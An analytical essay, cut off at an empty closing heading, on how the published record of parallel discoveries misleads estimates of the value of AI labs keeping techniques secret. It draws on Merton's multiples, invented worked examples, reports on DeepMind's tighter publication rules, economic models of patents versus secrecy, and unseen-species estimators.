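# Unpublished techniques and the estimated value of secrecy in AI research

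## Why parallel discovery is taken as evidence against secrecy

Companies that build large AI systems decide whether to publish each technical discovery or use it in secret. Several laboratories often reach the same idea within months of each other, and some outsiders conclude from this that secrecy gains a company very little, since a competitor will find the idea anyway. The conclusion matters to managers who pay to guard ideas and to governments that worry about foreign states acquiring them. However, it is based only on discoveries that have become known, so it leaves out any technique that a laboratory has successfully kept secret.

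### Techniques and weights

Here, a technique is know-how that makes an AI system better, or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls such techniques "algorithmic insights" and sorts them by the stage of work at which they apply. Those used before and during training include changes to a model's architecture (one of the study's examples is the transformer, the design behind most current language models), new training algorithms, and recipes for cleaning and selecting data. Those used after training include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Others, such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, make a finished model cheaper to serve.

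A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a different kind of asset from a technique. A thief with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model at once. Someone who learns a technique has nothing to run, but can apply it to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that if a competitor had obtained the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors described it publicly, the competitor would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of its own models, rather than a finished model.

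Weights and techniques also leak in different ways. A company can keep its weights on guarded servers, but its techniques are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and employees' memories. Important techniques aren't necessarily harder to leak, because some of the most important ideas are also the shortest to explain. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as consequential as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

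### Multiples and singletons

The study of repeated discovery is much older than AI. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts* gives the count as 148, most of them within the same decade. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that sociologists had since treated it as settled that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. Merton also supplied the terms "multiple", for a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently, and "singleton", for a discovery with only one finder on record.

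Calculus is the textbook example of parallel discovery. Isaac Newton had his version by about 1666 and left it in manuscript, which a few acquaintances saw. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz worked out his own in the mid-1670s and published it in 1684, two decades before Newton published a full account. Newton was in much the same position as a laboratory with a kept technique, one it uses but has not made public. His lead time, the period in which the first finder has sole use, was about nine years.

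Newton and Leibniz had also exchanged letters in the 1670s, and Newton's side later accused Leibniz of copying. The Royal Society appointed a committee in 1712, and Newton himself wrote its report. Historians now accept that both men discovered calculus independently. Independent discovery is just as hard to distinguish from diffusion, the spread of a technique by staff moves, talk, copying or theft, when the parties are AI companies.

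Merton wrote in a 1961 paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that singletons need special explanation. He thought a singleton was usually a forestalled multiple, meaning that others would have made the discovery if the first finder's publication had not reached them first. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts scientists' anxiety about priority among Merton's more plausible arguments for this view. People who fear being beaten to a result evidently believe that somebody else is close. Merton and Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud showed an interest in priority, although Freud's biographer said the subject had merely bored him.

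This anxiety shows what scientists believe about their competitors, and they may be wrong. The case of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher, supports Merton better. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. But historians know this only because they can compare Cavendish's results with the later publications.

Newer work uses citation data instead of the list of famous cases. *Is Science Inevitable?*, a 2025 study, covers more than 40 million journal articles and counts a multiple discovery wherever separate papers independently displace the same earlier reference, meaning that later papers cite them instead of it. The results support Merton's core argument, although the number of finders follows a long-tailed distribution rather than the Poisson distribution in his model (the pattern that independent chance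 events produce). The method can overcount multiples because two papers can displace the same reference without containing the same idea. Because it relies on citations, it also excludes discoveries that nobody published.

Merton was more careful than many who borrow from him. He wrote in 1963 that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually do not know how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they cannot tell how many people must try before success becomes likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of groups working on a problem to one or two, the discovery might not come in that period. He also distinguished routine problems, which he thought any scientist could solve by working on them seriously, from basic ones, for which he made no such claim.

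Merton thought that if a scientific genius's discoveries had stayed unknown, other scientists would eventually have made them again, but it would have taken many scientists rather than any single one. Suppose an AI laboratory keeps twenty techniques secret. Its competitors might together find all twenty while none of them has more than five. Judging by a count of rediscoveries, secrecy would seem to have failed completely, but the laboratory would still be ahead of each competitor.

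### What secrecy is supposed to buy

Secrecy delays the spread of a technique, and people want that delay for different reasons. A company wants to slow its competitors, and a government may want to slow another state. People who worry about misuse want to keep certain methods from individuals or small groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are particularly concerned about techniques applied after training, because a small team can use them to strengthen a publicly available model without paying to train one.

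The size of the delay depends on three lengths of time. Let *R* be the months until a rival, working without help, has the technique in use. Let *D* be the months until the rival has it in use through diffusion. Let *A* be the months the rival would need to adopt the technique from a published paper. A laboratory that publishes has a lead time of *A*. A laboratory that stays silent has a lead time of whichever is shorter, *R* or *D*. The gain from secrecy is therefore

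min(*R*, *D*) − *A*.

In an invented example, if a rival would take 18 months to find a method alone, will hear of it from a new employee after 10, and could have copied it from a paper in 3, secrecy gains the first finder 7 months. The argument from parallel discovery is that *R*, the time a rival needs alone, is small, while the argument from leaks is that *D*, the time until the rival hears of the method, is small. People tend to conflate the two arguments, although they rest on different evidence. A company can also do something to limit leaks, but it can do almost nothing to stop a competitor from having good ideas.

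All three lengths depend on who the rival is. A large competitor with similar chips and staff may find a technique quickly. A small group bent on misuse might never find it on its own, but it can wait for the second discoverer to publish. One laboratory's secrecy therefore protects against misuse only as long as everyone else who finds the technique also keeps it secret.

Even a short lead time has some value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms for language models halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that average held, a laboratory whose whole stock of techniques ran eight months ahead of a competitor's could match the competitor's results with about half the computing power. A single technique is worth much less than the whole stock, but one would still have to estimate its value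 before concluding that a lead of a few months is not worth keeping.

### The inference in steps

The argument relies on the rediscovery rate, which is the share of techniques that a second party finds independently within a stated time.

1. Of the AI techniques that outsiders know about, several groups found a large share independently and at about the same time.
2. So the rediscovery rate among those techniques is high.
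3. A technique that a laboratory keeps to itself is about as easy for others to find as the techniques that outsiders know about.
4. So a competitor would soon find a kept technique without help.
5. So secrecy buys little lead time.

The favourite recent example for step 1 is the pair of reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The independence of such cases is debatable, but a selective published record would undermine step 3. That step is rarely stated, though the argument needs it to get from published techniques to unpublished ones. The published record consists of all the techniques that outsiders can learn of from papers, reports, released models or public claims. If laboratories chose at random what to disclose, step 3 would be safe. If their choices depend on how hard a technique is for others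 to find, the record suffers from selection bias, meaning that the techniques outsiders can see differ systematically from those they can't. Finding more cases of parallel discovery for step 1 would not correct this bias, which could make secrecy look either weaker or stronger than it is.

There is some reason to doubt that all techniques are rediscovered at the same rate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that "shelf life", which includes the time until another party independently makes the same discovery, is weeks for some insights and years for others. They also note that some techniques are much easier for outsiders to notice. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before it answers, every competitor knows that the approach works and can assign people to reproduce it. A subtle training trick may leave no sign in the product. Outsiders are also more likely to have heard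 of the techniques that are easier to notice.

### Publication as a choice

Academic scientists have strong reasons to report a discovery that others have made independently, because credit goes to whoever is first. Merton described how this makes scientists secretive early in a project and then leads them to publish prematurely to stake a claim. A scientist who learns that someone else has the same result hurries to publish. But a company that profits from being the only user of a method has reason to keep it secret, and may gain nothing by announcing that it had the method too.

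For a long time the large AI laboratories published their research much as universities do, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, was among the most prolific. On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals before publication. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, three former researchers said that the group was most reluctant to share papers revealing innovations that competitors could exploit.

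DeepMind also held work back for reasons other than its commercial value. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times the company had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Such papers may contain no technique worth stealing, so not every unpublished DeepMind paper can be treated as a hidden advance.

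These accounts come from staff speaking to a newspaper, and they concern papers rather than techniques. They still raise a problem for step 3. If the former researchers are right, DeepMind was slowest to release the work most useful to a competitor, rather than delaying papers at random. An embargo also shifts publication dates, so two laboratories may appear to have found a method at nearly the same time when one had already been using it for half a year.

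Later reports suggest that the practice has spread, or at least lasted. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, describes more than one company withholding research that it might once have shared, which slows the exchange of ideas on which the field grew. Only the companies could count how much they withhold in total.

Tighter publication rules may also affect who stays. According to Zeki, which tracks the movement of AI talent, DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly twelve (Fortune, 2026). Of those who left in the preceding twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The decline coincided with the stricter rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to research-minded staff. The timing is weak evidence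 that the rules caused the decline, and DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But if Zeki's researchers are right, rules meant to delay competitors have also led people who know DeepMind's work to join them.

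## How leaving out kept techniques changes the estimate

The true rediscovery rate is the share of techniques found by AI laboratories in a given year, including those kept secret, that a second laboratory finds independently within twelve months. Outsiders have to estimate this rate from the published record. Their estimate will be too high if techniques found by two laboratories are much more likely to enter that record than techniques found by one, and too low if many second finders don't disclose their discovery.

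### The model

When two laboratories have found the same technique, outsiders count it as a multiple if they learn of both finders. If they learn of only one, they mistakenly count it as a singleton, and if they learn of neither, they don't count it at all. When only one laboratory has found a technique, outsiders either count it as a singleton or miss it too.

Four quantities describe this:

- *m* is the true share of techniques that a second laboratory finds within a year.
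- *s*₂ is the chance that such a technique appears in the record as a multiple.
- *s*₁ is the chance that it appears as a singleton.
- *b* is the chance that a technique with only one finder appears at all.

The share of multiples among the recorded techniques is then

*m*·*s*₂ / (*m*·*s*₂ + *m*·*s*₁ + (1 − *m*)·*b*).

To find out when this apparent share is larger than *m*, set it greater than *m*, cancel *m* from both sides and multiply by the denominator. That leaves *s*₂ > *m*·*s*₂ + *m*·*s*₁ + (1 − *m*)·*b*, or, after moving one term across,

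(1 − *m*)·*s*₂ > *m*·*s*₁ + (1 − *m*)·*b*.

When this holds, outsiders overestimate how often laboratories rediscover each other's techniques, and so underestimate secrecy.

Secrecy biases the count only when some techniques are more likely than others to reach the record. If *s*₁ is zero and *s*₂ equals *b*, the apparent share equals the true one, even if laboratories withhold 95% of what they find.

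Even where nobody keeps secrets, *s*₂ may be larger than *b*. Merton pointed out that published findings often go unnoticed until somebody else makes them again. He argued that a discovery made by several people has a better chance of being noticed. If so, a list of well-known discoveries contains too many multiples even without commercial secrecy.

### One hundred techniques

Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose there are 100 techniques, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Within a year, a second laboratory finds 60% of the easy ones (30) and 10% of the hard ones (5), so the true rediscovery rate is 35%.

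Suppose all 35 multiples become known, perhaps because the second finder always publishes and the original finder then admits to having had the method already. The finders of the other 65 techniques publish 20% of them, or 13. Outsiders then see 35 multiples among 48 techniques and estimate the rediscovery rate at 73%, about twice the true rate of 35%.

Secrecy protected all 52 of the techniques that outsiders cannot see, since nobody else found them for at least a year. Of these, 36 are hard and 16 are easy. Sorting the recorded techniques by difficulty would not be enough to correct the estimate, because the recorded share of multiples is too high in both groups. Of the 34 easy techniques on record, 30 are multiples, or 88% against a true 60%. Of the 14 hard ones, 5 are multiples, or 36% against a true 10%. The error is proportionally larger for the hard techniques.

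Now suppose that each finder of the same 100 techniques has a 20% chance of publishing and otherwise never publishes, whatever others publish. For a technique with two finders, the chance that both publish is 4%, so the 35 rediscovered techniques yield 1.4 multiples on average. The chance that exactly one of the two publishes is 32%, which adds 11.2 techniques that appear to have only one finder. The 65 techniques that really have one finder add 13 more. Outsiders therefore see 1.4 multiples among 25.6 techniques, or 5.5%. They would conclude that laboratories hardly ever find each other's techniques, although the true rate is still 35%.

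Finders keep the same 52 techniques secret in both versions. The apparent rate falls from 73% to 5.5% because different things happen to the other 48.

A middle case shows what decides the direction. Let every finder publish with the same chance *p*, and let *q* be the share of silent holders who come forward once a rival has published. Then *s*₂ is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)·*q*, *s*₁ is 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and *b* is *p*. Put these into the condition above and *p* cancels, leaving

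*q* > (1 + *m*)/2.

With a true rate of 35%, the record overstates rediscovery only if more than 67.5% of silent holders come forward. The threshold is never below one half, so if fewer than half of them come forward, the record understates rediscovery, however secretive or open the laboratories are otherwise. This result depends on finders publishing easy and hard techniques at the same rate, which they probably do not. But it shows that random publication would not make the count correct, because two laboratories must make themselves known for a multiple to be counted and only one for a singleton.

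### Whether silent holders come forward

Academic scientists with unpublished work have often come forward when someone else reached similar results. Charles Darwin wrote out his theory of natural selection in an essay of 1844 but didn't publish it. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a paper with much the same theory, and within weeks Darwin's friends had arranged for both men's work to be presented together. Merton describes a similar case in psychology. The Viennese physician Josef Breuer treated a patient by a new method in 1881–82 and was slow to publish. Sigmund Freud reported that he persuaded Breuer to agree to publish their joint work early because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results.

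Freud also recalled, with some nostalgia, that when nobody else worked in his field, his publications could lag far behind what he knew because he had no doubtful priority to defend. Concern for priority makes *q* large, so historical lists of multiples come from a setting where *q* was unusually large.

It is less clear what an AI company would do. Once a competitor has published a method, the company has little left to protect, and saying that it had the method first may impress investors or recruits. But confirming that it uses the method would also tell others that the method works at large scale and is worth copying. Staying silent also leaves competitors unsure which of several published methods the company relies on. Outsiders have no general figure for *q* among AI companies, so they cannot tell from the published record alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

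Some companies may also come forward with claims that are untrue or only partly true. The cocaine dispute that Merton recounts from Freud's letters shows how hard such claims are to settle. Freud had suggested to an ophthalmologist, Königstein, that he test cocaine as an eye anaesthetic, and had also spoken about cocaine to another friend, Carl Koller, who made the decisive experiments. Königstein then asked to be recognised as a co-discoverer, and the two men chose Freud and Julius Wagner as arbitrators. Freud sided with Koller and Wagner with Königstein, and decades later Freud could not remember what compromise they had reached. Counting this as a multiple discovery would also overlook that both men had heard about cocaine from Freud. Such false multiples raise the apparent rediscovery rate, and the model above does not account for them.

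### Hidden and forestalled multiples

Rediscoveries that both finders keep secret lower the apparent rate of rediscovery. In the version of the example where silent finders never come forward, both finders stay silent about 22.4 of the 35 rediscovered techniques, which is 30% of the 74.4 techniques missing from the record. A laboratory that holds one of these 22.4 techniques may believe that only it has the method, when a competitor has been using it for months.

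Secrecy only partly succeeds when two laboratories independently find the same technique and neither publishes it. Each has lost its advantage over the other, but they still keep the technique from everyone else. It would therefore be wrong to count every missing technique as a full success for secrecy.

Hidden multiples also become more common as laboratories publish less. If each laboratory publishes half of what it finds and never reveals the rest, 25% of the techniques found by two laboratories appear as multiples. If each publishes 20%, only 4% do. Tighter publication rules of the kind former DeepMind researchers described could therefore reduce visible parallel discovery even if laboratories have the same idea as often as before.

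A forestalled multiple is a technique that a competitor would soon have found if the first finder had not published it. It should count as a rediscovery when judging secrecy, because secrecy would not have kept it from the competitor for long. The relevant *m* is therefore the share of techniques that a second laboratory would find within a year if the first finder kept them secret. Forestalled multiples belong to this share but are recorded as singletons, which raises *s*₁ and lowers *s*₂.

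Cases in which early publication forestalls a competitor would have to be very common to reverse a strong bias. In the version of the example that gave 73%, suppose the original finders had published 10 of the 35 techniques early enough to forestall a competitor. Outsiders would then see 25 multiples among 48 techniques, or 52%, still well above the true rate of 35%. The finders would have to forestall competitors on about 18 of the 35 for the apparent rate to fall to the true rate.

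If all discoveries are "in principle multiples", as Merton wrote in the paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, forestalling must be very common. Brooke illustrates the idea with Darwin, arguing that someone else would have made his discovery if he had not, and that Wallace almost did. This is good evidence that another person nearly made one famous discovery first, but much weaker evidence about discoveries for which no second discoverer is known.

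Merton's thesis is hard to refute as a claim about all discoveries, because it is difficult to think of a published discovery that would count against it. Multiples support the thesis, and singletons count as multiples that publication cut short.

Merton's thesis is also hard to apply to secrecy because "in principle" sets no deadline for rediscovery. If someone finds a technique again after fifty years, Merton is right, but the original finder has still had fifty years of sole use. A company needs to know whether a competitor will find its technique in six months or six years.

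The thesis that other people would make the same discovery is testable if it sets a deadline, but only on unpublished discoveries, because people who have read a finding can no longer make it independently. One would take a set of findings kept private for a known period and count how many of them other people made in that time. Cavendish's unpublished papers are a small sample of this kind, and collections of undisclosed software flaws are a larger one.

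### Publishing what rivals are about to find

So far the finders have published easy and hard techniques at the same rate, but a company acting in its own interest would not. Keeping a technique secret delays a rival only by the time the rival would otherwise take to get the technique, minus the time it would need to adopt it from a paper. If a rival is four months from finding a technique and could adopt it from a paper in three, secrecy gains the company one month at most. By publishing, the company loses that month but gets the credit, which helps it hire researchers who want their names on papers. If the rival is two years away and leaks are unlikely, secrecy gains up to 21 months. So the company tends to publish what others are about to find and keep the rest secret.

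Managers have to guess how close their competitors are, and some will guess badly. A company that overestimates its competitors will publish techniques it could have kept secret for years. But even rough guesses can change the published record. In the example of 100 techniques, finders might publish 35% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones, which keeps the average at 20%.

| How finders publish | Apparent rate if silent holders never come forward | Apparent rate if they always do | Share coming forward at which the record is correct |
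|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all techniques | 5.5% | 49% | 67.5% |
| 35% of easy, 5% of hard | 14% | 66% | 41% |

The true rate is 35% throughout. Selective publication raises the apparent rate in every case, so fewer silent holders have to come forward before the apparent rate exceeds the true one. Half of the 100 techniques are hard, but under the selective rule only about 10% of the recorded ones are. Anyone who judges AI research by the recorded techniques will think that most techniques are easy to find.

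Selective publication therefore undermines step 3 of the argument from parallel discovery, even where the overall count happens to be right. Step 3 is the claim that kept techniques are about as easy to find as recorded ones.

### Little patents and big secrets

Economists have studied a similar choice, between patenting an invention and keeping it secret. Patenting is also a decision to disclose, because a patent must describe the invention publicly. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) reports that inventors patent only a fraction of inventions and that firms typically regard secrecy as more effective protection than patents. It contrasts these findings with the traditional view, which it illustrates with a 1991 remark that "no rational person with a patentable invention would fail to seek a patent".

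*Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) offers an explanation for both findings. In its model, two firms sell the same product. One, the innovator, discovers a cheaper way to make it, and only the innovator knows how much cheaper.

1. The innovator decides whether to take out a patent and how much of its know-how to reveal. Whatever it reveals allows the other firm, the follower, to cut its own costs by a corresponding amount.
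2. The follower looks at what the innovator has revealed, works out how much it is holding back, and decides whether to copy the revealed part. If there is a patent, copying carries a risk of damages. If there is none, copying is free.
3. Both firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises.

The innovator reveals some of its know-how voluntarily because a follower who believes its costs are very low will produce less and leave the innovator more of the market. Revealing know-how is more convincing than just claiming to have low costs, which nobody would believe, because a firm cannot reveal a method it does not have.

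The outcome depends on the size of the improvement. The innovator patents a small improvement and reveals everything, and the follower does not copy it because the saving is not worth the legal risk. The innovator also patents a medium improvement but reveals only part of it. The follower copies that part and expects to pay damages, which work like a licence fee. If patents are weak, the innovator does not patent a large improvement. It lets the follower use a limited part of the know-how for free and keeps the rest secret. Giving up any claim to damages signals that its advantage is very large, so the innovator can convince the follower of this while revealing less.

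In Anton and Yao's formulas, as the expected damages approach zero, the innovator reveals about half of its cost reduction and keeps the rest secret. If the old method cost 100 per unit and the new one costs 60, the innovator reveals enough for the follower to reach 80, which leaves the follower 20 behind. If the new method costs 20, the follower can reach 60 and is 40 behind.

Anton and Yao's historical example is Ford. Between 1913 and 1915, the company let journalists write about its unpatented assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. Competitors could learn a great deal from these accounts, but not everything they needed to make the system work. Anton and Yao suggest that Ford may have wanted competitors to see that its costs were extremely low and that competing with it directly would be unprofitable.

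The example also shows that a technique can be only partly published. Two laboratories might publish papers on what looks like the same method while each withholds different details that make it work well. Outsiders would count a multiple, but that count would be correct only for the published part.

### How well the model fits AI laboratories

The assumption of weak legal protection fits AI research well. In *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*, Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) explain that in the United States copyright covers source code but not what the code does, and that the Supreme Court's ban on patenting abstract ideas has made software much harder to patent. They cite the view that trade-secret law is the only form of intellectual property that reliably protects algorithms. Anton and Yao write that owners often cannot detect infringement when the invention is an improvement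 to a production process. A training method is such an improvement, and a competitor can use it on its own servers and sell only the finished model.

*Secrecy and Patents* notes that trade-secret law does not protect against independent discovery or reverse engineering. A company that expects a competitor to find its method soon therefore cannot rely on the courts to extend its lead.

The assumption about hidden costs only partly fits AI companies. Ford needed to reveal know-how, or at least found it useful, to convince others that it was ahead. An AI company can show that it is ahead by releasing a model for customers and competitors to test, without explaining how the model was made, so it has less reason to disclose than the innovator in the economic model. The follower in the economic model also cuts back when it sees a strong innovator, whereas an AI competitor may respond by putting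 more people on the problem.

A more serious limitation for judging rediscovery is that the follower in the main analysis does no research of its own, so it can never find what the innovator keeps back. Anton and Yao argue that if the follower could find it, patenting and revealing everything would still not be the best choice, and an innovator with a significant improvement would still keep part of it secret when patents are worthless. They add that the question needs further work. Their result explains why firms keep large innovations secret, but it does not show that firms keep the ones that others are unlikely to find.

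Large techniques may tend to be hard to find, but an important idea can be obvious to everyone who has the right hardware. If AI companies keep large techniques secret and those techniques are easy to find, the record will make secrecy look better than it is, because many hidden multiples will be missing. If the techniques are hard to find, the record will make secrecy look worse than it is, at least where silent holders come forward. Anton and Yao's model gives good reason to expect large techniques to be missing, and the argument from lead time gives reason to expect the same of hard ones.

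Competition can also make the record misleading about changes over time. *Innovation, Intellectual Property*, a study from Queen's University, finds that potential competition reduces the incentive to innovate but increases the use of intellectual property once an innovation succeeds. Together, these effects mean that as competition grows, patenting broadly rises and then falls, while innovation falls and then rises, so patent filings can increase while invention declines. The result does not carry over directly to AI papers, which give their authors no right to exclude anyone, but it is a reason to be careful when interpreting a rise or fall in the number of visible parallel discoveries.

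### Counting techniques and valuing them

The rediscovery rate counts every technique equally. Suppose that in the example a hard technique is worth ten times as much as an easy one. The 100 techniques are then worth 50 + 500 = 550 units. The 35% that a second laboratory also finds are worth 30 + 50 = 80 units, or about 15% of the total value. In the version where outsiders saw a rediscovery rate of 73%, the 36 hard techniques missing from the record are worth 360 units, about two-thirds of the total value.

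The value of keeping a technique secret is roughly its value per month multiplied by the months of lead time that secrecy adds. Even if techniques that are hard to discover were no more valuable per month than easy ones, secrecy would usually be worth more for the hard ones, because the laboratory that finds one has sole use of it for longer. A laboratory could lose most of its secrets within a few months and still get most of the possible benefit from the few that last.

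It is uncertain whether the techniques that are hard to find are also the valuable ones. Merton distinguished basic problems from routine ones and thought that solving the basic ones has far-reaching implications, which suggests a connection between difficulty and value. But a technique can also be hard to find because hardly anyone would want it. A company's decision to guard a technique does not prove that it is valuable. Buccafusco and colleagues observe that the legal tests for a trade secret establish only that the firm privately values the information enough to keep it secret, and firms can be wrong about its value.

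Secrecy is also riskier when most of the value lies in a few techniques. If a laboratory has a hundred secrets and one accounts for half of its advantage, it can lose that half when a single employee leaves or a competitor has the same idea, even if the other ninety-nine stay secret.

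## Statistical estimates of what was found but never published

AI laboratories don't announce how many techniques they keep secret, but statisticians have long estimated the size of a population from the part they have seen. *Estimating the Number of Species* (Bunge and Fitzpatrick, 1993), a review citing more than 120 works, mentions applications to animal species, the dies used to strike ancient coins and the errors in a software system. If these methods worked for AI techniques, outsiders could use the published ones to estimate how many remain unpublished, without the laboratories' help.

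### The Poisson model of multiples

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could explain why some discoveries have several finders. He imagined blindfolded men reaching into a tree and each grabbing an apple at random. Some apples end up in one hand, some in several, and some in none. If ideas have μ finders on average, and people hit on them independently, the chance that an idea has exactly *k* finders is

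e^(−μ) · μ^*k* / *k*!

where e is about 2.718 and *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*.

A list of multiples includes only discoveries with at least two finders, so anyone who fits the model to it has to extrapolate to ideas with one finder or none. Under the model, there should be μ/3 times as many ideas with three finders as with two. Suppose a list has 18 discoveries with two finders and 6 with three. The ratio is one third, so μ is 1, and there should also be 36 discoveries with one finder and 36 ideas that nobody found.

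In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton fitted a Poisson model to the lists of multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one finder, that Merton and Ogburn and Thomas had compiled. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of his own summaries, that the model predicted almost all the variation in the number of finders. He concluded that historians may have missed many multiples, especially those with few finders, and that a large share of possible discoveries are never made. In a 1986 analysis he estimated that over one third of ideas had no finder, which implies a mean below about 1.1 finders per idea.

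If μ is roughly 1, 37% of ideas have no finder and 63% have at least one. That is about 58 undiscovered ideas for every 100 discovered.

Those 58 are ideas that no one has had, whereas a kept technique has at least one finder. The model can be extended to include finders who don't publish, but then the published record no longer determines how many techniques were kept. Suppose each finder publishes with some fixed probability, whatever the others do. The number of known finders per idea then also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean of μ times that probability. The same published record, with a mean of 1, could arise if ideas have one finder on average and everyone publishes, or if they have five on average and each publishes with a 20% chance. In the first case, 100 recorded techniques correspond to 58 undiscovered ideas and no kept techniques. In the second, they correspond to one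 undiscovered idea and 57 kept techniques, more than nine in ten of which are hidden multiples.

### Whether the model fits

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that Simonton's model left out communication. They preferred a version with negative contagion, in which one discovery makes further discoveries of the same thing less likely. Simonton replied in 1986 that in his own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's, the mean and variance were nearly equal, as the simple Poisson model requires. Any contagion was small and positive, whereas their explanation required it to be negative.

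His reply has limited force on the question of secrecy, because a discovery that others would have repeated had they not learned of it appears to have only one discoverer, so lists of multiple discoveries omit it. There is separate evidence that disclosure prevents some repeated work. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, describes a study of the US patent office's switch to disclosing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%. The effect was modest, but many inventors may not have searched the patent record at all.

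A larger difficulty is that the distribution of multiples doesn't determine how many ideas nobody found. Simonton ran six simulations that added complications such as communication of successes and failures, and variation in the chance of success. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of ideas that nobody found.

In its citation data, *Is Science Inevitable?* found that more discoveries were made many times than the Poisson model predicts. The same long tail appears in Merton's 264 cases, Simonton's later list of 1,434 and a set of protein structures. The study instead fits a power law, in which the frequency of discoveries falls as a power of the number of finders. This curve may be a better description of discoveries made more than once, but it gives no usable estimate of how many ideas nobody found, because it rises without limit as the number of finders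 approaches zero.

The model also fits poorly with data that come closer to a complete count. With μ = 1, about 42% of all discoveries should have more than one finder. Clancy points out that lists of famous multiples show only that parallel discovery is possible, since nobody compiled them by surveying all ideas. Structural biologists deposit almost every protein model they complete in a shared database, usually in confidence until they publish. This let a study by Hill and Stein see when two teams had been working on the same or closely related proteins, which it found for 2.9% of proteins. A Poisson model matches that figure with a mean of about 0.06, which would imply some 1,650 undiscovered ideas for every 100 discoveries, instead of 58.

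Neither number applies to AI. The protein count misses forestalled multiples, which are discoveries a second team would have made if the first hadn't published. Clancy also concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for other ideas. A method for making models reason better is probably more like those big ideas than an average protein is.

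### Unseen species

Ecologists have a similar problem when they try to estimate how many species live in an area where they have trapped only some. They count how many species they caught once, *f*₁, and how many they caught twice, *f*₂. If many species turned up only once, there are probably many more that did not turn up at all. The statistician Anne Chao published a simple lower bound for the number of unseen species in 1984:

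*f*₁² / (2 · *f*₂)

If outsiders have seen 30 techniques once and 10 twice, there are at least 900/20 = 45 that they have not seen.

The derivation of the formula gives each technique its own rate λ, the number of times one would expect to come across it. The expected numbers of techniques seen zero, one and two times are the sums, over all techniques, of e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum cannot exceed the first sum multiplied by twice the third. Dividing by twice the third sum gives a lower bound on the number of unseen techniques, which is estimated by using the observed counts in place of the expected ones. The unseen number equals the bound if all techniques are equally easy to come across, and is larger if some are much harder.

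In *Estimating the number of unseen species*, Efron and Thisted (1976) estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. His known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 twice. Chao's later formula gives a lower bound of about 23,800 unused words. Efron and Thisted used more of the data and got a lower bound of about 35,000.

Shakespeare's texts cannot give an upper bound on his vocabulary. He might have known a million further words, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a body of work that size. On average only one of them would have appeared, so the texts would look almost the same whether he knew them or not. An older model by the statistician Ronald Fisher fitted the word counts extremely well and implied that Shakespeare's vocabulary was infinite.

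Bunge and Fitzpatrick reach the same conclusion about the general problem. However many classes one has observed, many very small ones may remain unobserved. The statistician I. J. Good, who developed some of the early methods, told them he thought one could usually get only an approximate lower bound.

For AI techniques, even the lower bound is doubtful. If a technique counts as seen once for each laboratory that makes it public, the 45 unseen techniques include ideas that no laboratory has found, and all 45 could be such ideas. Copying also distorts the count. If 5 of the 10 techniques seen twice reached the second laboratory through the first one's paper, only 5 techniques were independently seen twice and 35 were seen once, which raises the bound from 45 to about 122.

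If a company has decided never to publish some kind of work, the method also misses it entirely, because that work does not affect the number of techniques seen once or twice. Efron and Thisted warned that their estimates hold only if the known works are typical of the undiscovered ones, and that they would not expect valid results if, for example, the newly discovered writings were all business letters. Techniques that a company keeps secret for their commercial value are likely to be just as different from those in its published papers.

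### Capture and recapture

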